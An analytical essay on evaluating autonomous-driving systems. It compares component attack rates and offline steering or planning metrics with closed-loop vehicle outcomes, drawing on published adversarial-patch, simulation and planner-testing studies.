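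One patch made the detector YOLOv3 miss the stop sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but at 15 to 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car in the study needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph. At that speed and 20 frames a second, it travels from 20 m to 15 m from the sign in about seven frames. If frames are independent, the chance that the detector finds the sign in all of four given frames is about 67%, and the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

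The highest rate, 71.2%, is also misleading. It is an unweighted average over the nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, never found even a clean sign beyond 20 m. Its average miss rate for the clean sign, calculated the same way, was about 66%, so the patch added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

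This also casts some doubt on the results that show no violations. From 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to stop, so with YOLOv2 it should have run even a clean sign, yet the main results show no violations with or without the patch. A later comparison in the same study includes only the speeds at which the car always stopped without an attack, and it leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. For YOLOv2, I would rely only on the result at 25 mph.

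### Runs of missed frames

Suppose a patch makes a detector miss a sign in 70% of frames, and the car fails only after ten misses in a row. If the frames are independent, the probability of missing the sign in ten given consecutive frames is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The 70% miss rate then seems fairly harmless for the car, even though it looks alarming for single images.

Misses are probably not independent, though, because the braking car moves only 0.75 m between frames, so successive images show the sign from nearly the same angle and in the same light. A detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If it does so 95% of the time and the overall miss rate stays at 70%, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.7 × 0.95^9, or 44%. If the detector always either misses the sign in all ten frames or detects it in all ten, the probability is 70%.

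In their simulation, Wang and colleagues dropped detections at random within each distance range, which assumes that misses in the same range are independent of each other. This breaks up long runs of misses and probably makes the car look safer than it would be. Replaying the detector's actual outputs frame by frame would have avoided the problem.

Their result also depends on the brakes and the tracker. They tested an existing patch against the detector YOLOv5 at 35 mph with other settings. When the car could brake at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign. When they limited braking to 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. Autoware is another driving program, and its tracker drops an object after five misses. With the weaker brakes the car needs 36 m to stop instead of about 20 m, so it has to detect the sign from further away, where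 the patch works better. Rain could have the same effect. The comparison doesn't include a sign without the patch, so some of these violations may have happened anyway.

The tracker protects the car against scattered missed detections, but an attacker can also target the tracker itself and may need only a few well-chosen errors to defeat it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks on detection alone had to succeed in more than 98% of cases to affect tracking. On recorded street videos, the paper's attack on the tracker succeeded nearly every time after altering an average of three frames, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

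### Attacks designed for the whole vehicle

Zero violations might mean that a car with a tracker is hard to fool, or that earlier researchers had optimised their patches for the wrong goal. To find out, Wang and colleagues redesigned two of the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracker, and the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. In the table, the critical range is the stretch of road where missing the sign can still affect whether the car stops.

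| Detector | Misses overall, before → after | Misses in the critical range, before → after | Runs past the stop line, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 25 mph: 0% → 40%; 30 mph: 0% → 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 25 mph: 0% → 0%; 30 mph: 0% → 80%; 35 mph: 0% → 100% |

(A further patch for YOLOv5, with an extra adjustment, made the car run the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph.)

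With the old patch, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 71.2% of frames and the car always stopped at 25 mph. With the new patch, YOLOv5 missed it in 62.3% of frames and the car never stopped at 35 mph. The detectors and speeds differ, but ranking these two attacks by overall rate would make the harmless one look more dangerous. The rate in the critical range is a better guide, because it changed much more than the overall rate when the violations appeared, but it doesn't determine the outcome either. With the new YOLOv5 patch, whose rate in the critical range is 57.4%, the car never ran the sign at 25 mph and always did at 35 mph.

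Unlike the other older attacks, one aimed at pedestrian detection did cause failures. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that makes detectors miss the wearer. Without any redesign, it caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. With YOLOv2, the car hit the pedestrian in every run at 30 and 35 mph. With YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, it never hit the pedestrian at 25 mph, but at 35 mph it did in 80% and 60% of runs, respectively. The redesigned pattern raised the average collision rate to about 82%.

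The study supports a narrower claim than its first result suggests. A high miss rate can be harmless, but a designer who knows how the car brakes can make it dangerous, and one who has never considered braking sometimes will too.

### Tests on commercial cars

Some of the same researchers later tested patched signs on four rented or borrowed car models from 2023 and 2024. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide signs. The cars' networks are secret, so the researchers designed the patches on public detectors and hoped the patches would also work on the cars. They tested 30 combinations, using two types of sign and two public detectors, and drove each one three times.

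The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car model. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to detectors the attacks had not been designed on.

One possible reason is memory. To test for it, Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still retained the sign, whereas a tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds. Because a single detection during the approach is enough to store a sign, this memory makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign more effective.

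Suppose the car has five chances to store a sign on its approach, and an attack on the component has an independent 50% chance of working each time. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work all five times, which has a probability of 0.5^5, or 3.1%. Making the car recognise a false sign requires it to work at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%. When Wang and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to measured rates, using a range of speeds and memory times, the success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and that of another from 87.1% to 45.1%. These results are calculated and again assume independence.

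Memory doesn't explain the road results very well. One of the four cars showed no sign of memory but still resisted all six patches tried on it, and the car that failed twice did have memory. Some of the patches may not have worked on an unfamiliar network, in which case the rest of the car had no perception error to compensate for.

The cars also travelled at only 5 mph, on a car park roof. At that speed a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover 50 m, but at 35 mph it takes about three, so the detector has far fewer chances to find the sign. Each car passed or failed based on what its display showed, so the tests are evidence about driver assistance, not about whether a car would have stopped by itself.

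### Perception attacks in closed loop

More recent studies use the attacked network to drive a vehicle and observe how the vehicle behaves. Several found unsafe driving or needless braking, but the amount was seldom proportional to the number of perception errors.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, put a pattern on pedestrians' shirts that a network may mistake for a stop sign. They tested it on the driving program SimLingo at a junction in the CARLA simulator. One pedestrian wearing the pattern and standing by the road raised the number of stop-sign reports per run from 10.1 to 18.2, but the car made no full stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, produced 25.8 reports when they stood still, and the car still did not stop. When the two walked along with the car, the reports fell to 22.3, but the car stopped in five of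 ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the walking, which kept the pattern in view for longer and slowed the car earlier.

The samples are small, though. Two walking pedestrians in plain shirts stopped the car once in ten runs, and two wearing a picture of a red flower without the adversarial changes stopped it three times. A gap as large as five stops to one would arise by chance about one time in seven. The experiment clearly shows that many false reports can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, but it is only weak evidence that the adversarial pattern stopped the car.

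*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack by a vehicle that shares perception data with others nearby. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by no more than half a metre per frame. A test that counts missed or invented objects would probably miss this, because the car is still there and its reported outline largely overlaps the true one. In closed-loop simulation, the false data led to needless braking in 75% of scenarios where the car seemed to drift into the lane, and raised the risk of collision in 40% of those where it seemed to drift away. The tracker and the prediction module had built up the small errors into a false course (the next section deals with such accumulation). The result applies only where vehicles exchange data and the attacker takes part in the exchange.

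An attack can also target a learned planner directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested this on recorded drives in the NAVSIM benchmark. Altering the pixels of each frame separately caused collisions in 38.4% of cases, and using one physical patch for all frames caused them in 13.6%. The patch also raised the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%, but it never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. NAVSIM scores a planned path against recorded traffic, so the planner never receives the images that its own mistakes would produce. The benchmark therefore falls between counting image errors and testing in a full closed loop.

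Most of the evidence on physical vehicles comes from small robots. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, drove model cars at 1 to 2 m/s and projected false lane lines onto the floor, which made the cars steer well away from their normal course. In these cars, the network's output goes almost straight to the steering, with no tracker, second sensor or planner to correct it. They resemble the simulated car that braked for cows in that respect.

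Whether an attack counts as a failure also depends on the specification. The attacker in *Beyond Crash* (2026) drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the attacking car and tries to lead the victim to a chosen destination while the victim appears to drive normally. If the attack works, the victim can satisfy "never hit anything" and "stay on the road" throughout. A tester would need a requirement about the route to detect the attack.

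### Reading a component attack rate

Researchers still publish rates for components. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% for patches against three driving models that combine vision and language. The test fed the models sequences of frames from CARLA and judged their answers. These rates are 12 to 20 times as high as the share of inappropriate actions without patches, so unlike the 71.2% for YOLOv2, they can't be mostly background error. The patches therefore change what the models recommend, but the test didn't measure how often a car following those recommendations would crash.

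A stricter definition of attack success helps only in part. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts an attack on a pedestrian as successful only if no predicted box overlaps the person. This excludes cases in which the detector finds part of the person, but the measure still counts individual images, so it doesn't distinguish ten misses in a row from ten scattered over a minute.

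Closed-loop rates can also mislead, because a simulated car may wander or brake oddly without any attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) therefore subtracts the deviation of an unattacked run from that of the attacked run, and counts a success only if the excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. If the stop-sign studies had likewise reported miss rates as the excess over the rate for a clean sign, the figure for YOLOv2 would have been about 5% instead of 71.2%.

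A component rate is useful for comparing two versions of a detector on the same images, or for showing that a weakness exists and where to look for it. To draw conclusions about the vehicle, a tester also needs to know at which distances the misses occur, how long they last, what the detector does without the attack, and which other sensors and brakes the vehicle has. With that information, the tester can carry out the first three steps of Dreossi and colleagues' procedure and rule out many errors as harmless before generating any images. To assess the remaining errors, the tester has to run the whole system.

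## Small errors that add up in a closed loop

A detector can miss objects in most frames without causing a crash, but much smaller errors can cause one if they add up. A car goes where its network steers it, so steering errors that look negligible in every single image can still take it off the road. The fifth premise, that a component without large errors makes a safe system, can therefore fail. A manufacturer relies on this premise if it releases a steering network because the network did well on recorded drives.

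### Offline and online tests

In an offline test, a network's outputs do not affect the images it receives. For steering, the images come from a recorded drive, along with the angle θ that the driver chose for each one. The network predicts an angle θ̂ for each image, and the tester usually reports the mean absolute error, the average of |θ − θ̂| over all images. If a predicted angle would steer the car towards a ditch, the next image still shows the road from where the human driver was.

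In an online test, the network steers a real or simulated car, and the camera takes each new image from wherever the car has moved. The tester judges the whole run against a specification, such as "the car is never more than a metre from the centre of its lane". Driving researchers also call online testing closed-loop evaluation and offline testing open-loop evaluation.

### How a small error grows

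Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with its heading off by 0.5 degrees, and nothing corrects it. The car moves 20 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.17 m, sideways each second, so it is a metre off course after just under six seconds. If the front wheels are off by 0.5 degrees instead, the car follows a curve and the heading error keeps growing. With 2.7 m between the axles, the car is a metre off course after about 1.2 seconds.

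If the 0.5-degree heading error instead changes sign at every frame, 20 times a second, the car weaves by less than a centimetre. The mean absolute error is 0.5 degrees in both cases, so an offline test that reports only this average gives the same result for both. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) likewise distinguish random noise, which a car can often tolerate, from a lasting bias to one side, which they say inevitably leads to a crash.

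That is too strong if the network steers back towards the centre when the car is off it. Suppose it corrects by one degree for every metre of offset. A bias of 0.5 degrees then leaves the car half a metre off centre, where the bias and the correction cancel out. Similarly, the cruise control in the first section ran slightly slow but held its speed. An offline test on a good driver's recording can't measure this correction, because the recording contains hardly any images from half a metre off centre.

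Many driving networks learn by imitating recorded human drivers, so their training data includes few of the situations that human drivers avoid. A small error takes the car slightly outside the situations in that data, the network makes larger errors there, and these take the car further outside.

In a simplified worst case, a network errs on one in 10,000 familiar images and never recovers after its first error. In a minute of driving at 20 frames a second, it would get 0.12 frames wrong on average in an offline test. In an online test the average is about 69, because every frame after the first error is also wrong. Over two minutes the offline average doubles, while the online average nearly quadruples to about 266.

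*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured a milder form of this drift in a driving model called garage. It checked whether the model's planned position two seconds ahead stayed within a one-metre corridor around a human driver's path. Inside junctions, the plan left the corridor in 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and in 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached itself.

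### Steering networks tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two published steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios. In 2021 they added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios, which together covered every pair of values of 32 scene attributes, such as weather and road type. That study is *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*

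The networks had learned from real footage of human driving. For each scenario, the commercial simulator PreScan produced a sequence of images with correct steering angles for the offline test. For the online test, the network then drove the same scenario in the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues accepted an offline result if the mean steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and an online result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

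| Network and study | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 2019 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur, 2019 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |
| Autumn, 2021 | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, 2021 | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda, 2021 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 34% to 44% of scenarios in the first study and in 46% to 63% in the second. In all but two of these disagreements, the network passed the offline test and failed the online one. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. The two exceptions were close to both thresholds, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car stayed within the limit in those scenarios only because the road was short.

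The tester learned very little from an offline pass. In the 2021 study, the cars failed online in 224 of all 270 runs (83%) and in 150 of the 194 runs that had passed offline (77%). The 76 offline failures were more informative, since 74 of them also failed online.

The online failure rate is so high that it probably reflects these particular networks more than steering networks in general. The real test footage was all sunny, while the scenarios included rain, snow and fog. The offline threshold also seems generous. To derive it, Ul Haq and colleagues calculated that an error of 2.5 degrees moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a fixed heading error, but if the front wheels were off by 2.5 degrees, a car with 2.7 m between its axles would end up about 4 m off course in the same time. They also could not confirm the unit of the recorded steering angles.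 A stricter threshold would turn some offline passes into failures, although they report that halving it did not change their conclusion.

They also looked for conditions under which the offline test would be enough. From more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate, they extracted rules that predict whether the two tests agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most reliable rule predicted disagreement on curved roads, where Autumn's two results differed about 95% of the time.

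### Planners that do well on recordings

Newer end-to-end models map camera images to a planned path, typically the car's positions over the next few seconds. The usual offline measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached.

This measure has problems even before the planner controls the car. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, so an average over it can hide poor performance in emergencies. A lane change to the left may also have the same displacement error as one to the right, even if there is a car in one of the lanes. They cite a simple model that was competitive on an offline leaderboard without using camera images. On a straight, quiet road, a planner can score well by continuing the car's current motion.

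NeuroNCAP tests planners in emergencies by rebuilding streets from recorded drives and putting a stopped, oncoming or crossing car in the planner's way. According to Gao and colleagues, its developers found that two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs. Theocharous and colleagues ran UniAD and another planner, SparseDrive, on the same benchmark and measured collision rates of 66.7% for UniAD and 52.7% for SparseDrive, so the exact rate evidently depends on the set-up. On ordinary recordings, these two planners' collision rates were 1.01% and 0.23% by the offline measure, for plans three seconds ahead.

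Those offline and online rates differ partly because the NeuroNCAP situations are much more dangerous than ordinary driving. Theocharous and colleagues also tested the planners offline on 20 dangerous scenes, before and after further training on similar scenes. The online test used different scenes that were also dangerous.

| Planner | Displacement error at 3 s, offline | Collisions at 3 s, offline | Collisions in NeuroNCAP, online |
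|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16.77 m → 1.99 m | 9.64% → 3.63% | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.97 m → 2.39 m | 10.82% → 7.69% | 52.7% → 28.2% |

UniAD collided almost as often as before, even though its displacement error fell by 88%. SparseDrive's error rose, while its collision rate nearly halved. A planner that swerves left where the reference path swerves right has a large displacement error but may still avoid a crash. The offline collision measure correctly showed an improvement for both planners, but a larger one for UniAD than for SparseDrive.

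Gao and colleagues also cite a newer benchmark, NavSafe-∞, which tests 28 kinds of dangerous event. The best of 20 learned planners handled 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules handled 81%. Better offline scores did not reliably lead to better driving.

### Failing an ordinary turn

Right-angle turns are part of everyday driving, unlike emergencies, which a planner may fail to handle because it has hardly ever encountered them. Gao and colleagues collected 269 turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that rebuild real streets. They counted a turn as failed if the car left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction.

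For comparison, they used NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives from the previous section. It scores a four-second plan made from a recorded image. Its second version also scores plans made from images rendered near the position the human driver reached four seconds later. On NAVSIM's turns, the four models in the table planned successfully in 86% to 95% of cases, even though the rule for success was stricter than in the simulators.

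| Driver | NAVSIM score, second version | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Recorded human | 94.5 | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

WA-JEPA, the model with the highest NAVSIM score, passed the fewest turns in AlpaSim, and the model with the lowest score passed the most. Across the six published models in the study, only about a tenth of the failed turns ended in a collision with another vehicle in which the model was at fault.

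In HUGSIM, each turn had eight slightly different starts. For most models, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed drives looked much the same until the car entered the junction, when their headings began to diverge.

Gao and colleagues tested whether such small differences caused the failures by rotating the car four degrees at the junction entry, on turns that a model normally passed. When they rotated it towards the model's weaker side, the car failed 3 of 17 turns with garage, 5 of 27 with a model they had trained themselves and 14 of 44 with WA-JEPA. Rotating it the other way caused no failures, and shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

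They then tried to rescue 71 failed turns by rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. This worked for 36 turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction worked for only 3. A real car could not use this correction because it requires knowing the human driver's path, but the experiment shows that the plans were off by only a degree or two.

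On straight roads, the models usually corrected their drift. Four models tested in Odyssey (garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and the researchers' own) completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches as long as the turns, but only 33% to 56% of the turns. Accumulated small errors therefore don't fully explain the failures. The models also corrected their heading too little inside the junction, and Gao and colleagues did not establish why.

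Driving models do seem to benefit from training on situations that their own driving led to. The researchers had trained their own model partly on such situations, labelled with the correct way back. Without this part of the training, the share of turns it passed was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

### Correct perception and a crash

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested how driving models cope with unfamiliar situations. They built 100 pairs of routes, with the same road and traffic within each pair, and ran both routes as online tests in the CARLA simulator. One route contains a familiar CARLA situation, and the other changes one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

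In one situation, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The model TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way, planned to continue at full speed and hit it. A perception test would have counted its detection as a success. Another model, PlanT 2.0, makes no perception errors at all because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. Its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. The changed routes were not impossible, since a hand-written program with access to the simulator's data completed 95% of them. (The next section deals with tests of planners on their own.)

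Changes to the rest of the vehicle can also change the closed-loop result while the network stays the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, put a layer between the planner VAD and the simulated car. The layer adjusts VAD's planned path, discards versions that come too close to the predicted positions of other vehicles, and brakes if necessary. Over 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 42.26 to 55.89. VAD's weights did not change, so its offline error on any fixed set of recordings would be the same with and without the layer.

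### What offline tests can predict

Offline tests still have advantages. A tester can run each new version of a network on the same recordings, without half an hour of simulation per scenario. The results are repeatable, unlike those of the flaky simulators described earlier. Real recordings also contain no simulator errors.

This last advantage matters because a model's closed-loop score depends on the simulator as well as the model. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim. Gao and colleagues tested seven models in three simulators. The developers of five of them had used one of the simulators to train their model or report results. Each of the five did best on that simulator, with an average pass rate of 64%, compared with 36% on the other two. When Gao and colleagues replaced the program that turns plans into steering in Odyssey, their own model passed half as many turns.

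Researchers have also found offline measures that predict driving better than the average error. Codevilla and colleagues trained a range of steering networks in CARLA and compared their offline errors with how well they drove. The correlation was weak, and some networks with very low errors drove catastrophically. The correlation improved when the offline test included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, probably because these show roughly what a car sees when it points the wrong way.

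They also replaced the squared error with other measures, the best of which had a correlation with driving performance more than 60% stronger. Aich and colleagues single out two of these measures. One sorts each steering angle into left, straight or right and counts how often the network picks the wrong category. The other counts the images in which the error exceeds a fixed fraction of the correct angle, such as 10%, so the same small error can count on a straight road but not in a sharp bend.

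Codevilla and colleagues tested only steering, in two small towns. Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 longer routes in CARLA, with more kinds of driving error, and found even weaker correlations. Their measure gives more weight to images on which the network is uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty from repeated predictions, as Stocco and colleagues did with the Donkey Car, and multiply the error by a power of the predictions' variance. The new measure improved the correlation with closed-loop driving by over 13% compared with earlier measures. They report a larger gain on a small real car, on a route with five turns and three pedestrians crossing.

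An improvement of 13% would raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.57, which is still too low to clear a car for the road. The measure also adds up several errors with tuned weights, so a tester should check it on networks that were not used in the tuning. The measure may be more useful for choosing which recorded situations to rebuild in a simulator.

An offline test may be enough for some systems. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a network that only warns the driver. Its outputs don't steer the car, so its errors can't accumulate through the car's position.

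## Learned planners and adversaries that react

A planner usually receives a list of positions and speeds instead of an image, and its mistakes are bad decisions, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Sensor noise stays the same whatever our car does, but the lorry's driver may brake, swerve or speed up in response. The sixth premise is that testers can treat people who react like this as free disturbances.

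### From a signal to an opponent

A disturbance fixed in advance might make a simulated pedestrian step off the kerb after three seconds. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning instead follows a policy, a rule that maps the current state to the next action, so it might make the pedestrian step out when the car is 24 m away.

If the planner never changes and the simulator repeats exactly, a policy exposes no failure that a fixed signal couldn't, because the tester could record the pedestrian's movements and replay them with the same result. The two differ when the planner changes. Suppose a planner hesitates for 0.3 s before braking. At 15 m/s the car then needs 27 m to stop, so it hits a pedestrian who steps out 24 m ahead. An update then makes the car pull away more gently, and it arrives half a second later. A pedestrian on a fixed timetable now steps out 31.5 m ahead and the car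 stops in time, although the planner still hesitates. A pedestrian who reacts to the car waits until it is 24 m away, which exposes the same fault.

If engineers then retrain the planner against this pedestrian, and the tester trains a new pedestrian against the new planner, the search becomes a game. For a fixed planner π, the tester looks for the adversary a that minimises the score c(π, a). The engineers want the planner whose worst case is best:

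max over π of min over a of c(π, a).

An adversarial policy is trained to make one particular opponent do badly. It can influence the opponent only through its moves in their shared environment, not by altering the opponent's inputs or memory. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave and colleagues, demonstrated the idea in games between two simulated robots, such as a penalty shootout. The victims had trained by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves, for at least 680 million time steps. But they were still worse than people at these games, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), so their defeats might have reflected a lack of skill.

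### Crashes that no planner could avoid

A pedestrian who is free to do anything can always cause a collision. Our braking car needs 22.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. If the pedestrian steps out 1 m ahead, the remaining gap is 1 − 22.5 = −21.5 m, no matter how good the planner is. If the pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead, a car that brakes at once stops with 1.5 m to spare, but the hesitant planner leaves a gap of −3 m.

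Only the second crash reveals a fault in the planner, but a search that minimises the gap selects the first. Without restrictions, the search will keep moving the pedestrian closer to the bumper.

Whether a collision was avoidable also depends on how far back one looks. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 10 m ahead of the car. At 15 m/s, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s even if it brakes as soon as the pedestrian appears. If the planner had slowed to 9 m/s while passing the van, the car could have stopped within 8.1 m and avoided the collision. We can't determine from the physics alone whether a good driver would slow down for every parked van.

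### Restricting the adversary

One remedy is to limit what the adversary can do. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer point out that no driving program can avoid every accident. They simulated a car turning left onto a main road, where the other cars follow a model of normal driving that keeps its distance and respects right of way. Every 0.18 s, the adversary may change another car's acceleration by 1.5 or 3 m/s² in either direction, switch its turn signal or change whether it intends to turn. Each action also has a probability, which the search uses to look for likely failures. In one of the collisions they found, the other driver sped up after the driving program had determined that the turning car could cross first. That could happen on a real road, and the adversary has no action that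 would make a car jump to a new position or steer into the turning car on purpose.

The tester can also put traffic rules in the score. Corso and colleagues' survey cites a method that penalises disturbances for breaking constraints, which can make adversarial drivers obey traffic law. With a 5 m penalty for stepping out illegally, the pedestrian at 1 m still scores −16.5, far below the −3 of the informative crash. The penalty has to exceed anything the adversary could gain by breaking the rule, or the tester has to forbid the action outright. But forbidding it would leave real situations untested, because people do run red lights and a planner should brake for them when it can.

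A different approach leaves the search alone and sorts the crashes afterwards. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) sorts its scenarios this way and criticises earlier falsification methods for not doing so. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

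v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed and 6.5 m/s² its assumed braking. At 15 m/s this comes to 18.8 m. Our car brakes at only 5 m/s², so the rule would blame it for hitting someone who appeared at 20 m. The words "at any instant" also need care, since the road is usually clear at some point before a pedestrian jumps out. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats the result as only weak evidence of a weakness that engineers could correct.

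*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar, a laser sensor, detected the other party in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. This suits the study's vehicle, which travels at 3 m/s. Our car at 15 m/s could stop for an obstacle that it first detects at 30 m, but if it never brakes, it hits the obstacle after two seconds. The rule would count that collision as unavoidable, because the sensors had detected the obstacle in only 40 of the 60 frames. It would also count every crash in which the sensors missed something in plain view as unavoidable, which makes sense in a test of the planner alone but not in a test of the whole car.

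The most convincing way to show that a crash was avoidable is to have another driver avoid it. In *Fail2Drive*, a hand-written program that completed 95% of the changed routes served as this second driver. If the second driver also crashes, a better one might still have avoided the crash. An adversary that reacts may also behave differently towards the second driver, which complicates the comparison.

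Formal rules of responsibility determine who caused a crash. Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, introduced the best-known set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017. One of its rules sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead. In a simplified example, two cars travel at 15 m/s, and the front one can brake at 8 m/s², so it stops within 14.1 m. Ours reacts after 0.2 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 25.5 m and must stay at least 11.4 m behind. Our planner is at fault if it follows at 8 m and hits the car in front, but the other driver is at fault if they cut in 6 m ahead and brake at once, causing a crash.

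A tester can write this distance as an ordinary STL formula, but somebody has to choose the numbers in it. For example, the required distance rises to 14.3 m if the front car can brake at 10 m/s². A car may also be able to avoid a crash that wouldn't be its fault, such as by stopping for a driver who ignores its right of way. For finding bugs, testing whether a crash was avoidable seems more useful than testing who was to blame, because engineers want to prevent avoidable crashes even when their car isn't at fault. A regulator or a court may care more about blame.

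### Two recent tests of driving planners

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning module of Baidu's Apollo. The planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, and then runs the rules and optimisers for that scene. Kim and colleagues read the code to find which scenes can follow each other, so this is not a black-box test. They could test 30 of the 80 possible transitions.

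They combined these transitions with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down. This gave 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then changed the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed at random and kept the variants with the best scores. The score combined the average distance between the vehicles with our car's average offset and angle from its lane. A run failed if the car hit something, stood still for too long or didn't complete its trip or an emergency stop.

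Kim and colleagues traced the 520 failures in 20,635 runs to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In a nine-hour comparison, random testing found 40% as many distinct bugs as SafePlanner.

In 407 of the 520 failures, the car stopped for good or failed its mission without crashing. The other 113 came from the four causes that can involve a collision, though in some of those runs the car got stuck instead. One bug was in a check on whether two lanes are close enough for a lane change. The limit was 3.8 m between their centres, but the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the car never changed lane. A specification that only prohibited collisions would have missed this bug.

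One of the collisions was clearly avoidable. The car reliably detected a stationary vehicle about 20 m ahead and could brake at 6 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 6.5 m. Kim and colleagues attribute the collision to an optimiser that prioritised comfort and prevented full braking. But by their figures, steady braking at about 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, so it must have braked very gently or very late. The 20 collisions with vehicles that cut in are harder to judge, because the classification doesn't separate cut-ins that left room to brake from those that didn't.

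*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lets an engineer request tests in ordinary language, for example a turning truck at a junction in Munich. A language model converts the request into settings for a map and a traffic simulator. It can then add vehicles, change their routes or make their drivers more aggressive. Because every change to the traffic goes through the simulator, at least 94% of the edited scenarios were physically possible. The figure was 31% for an earlier tool that had a language model write coordinates directly.

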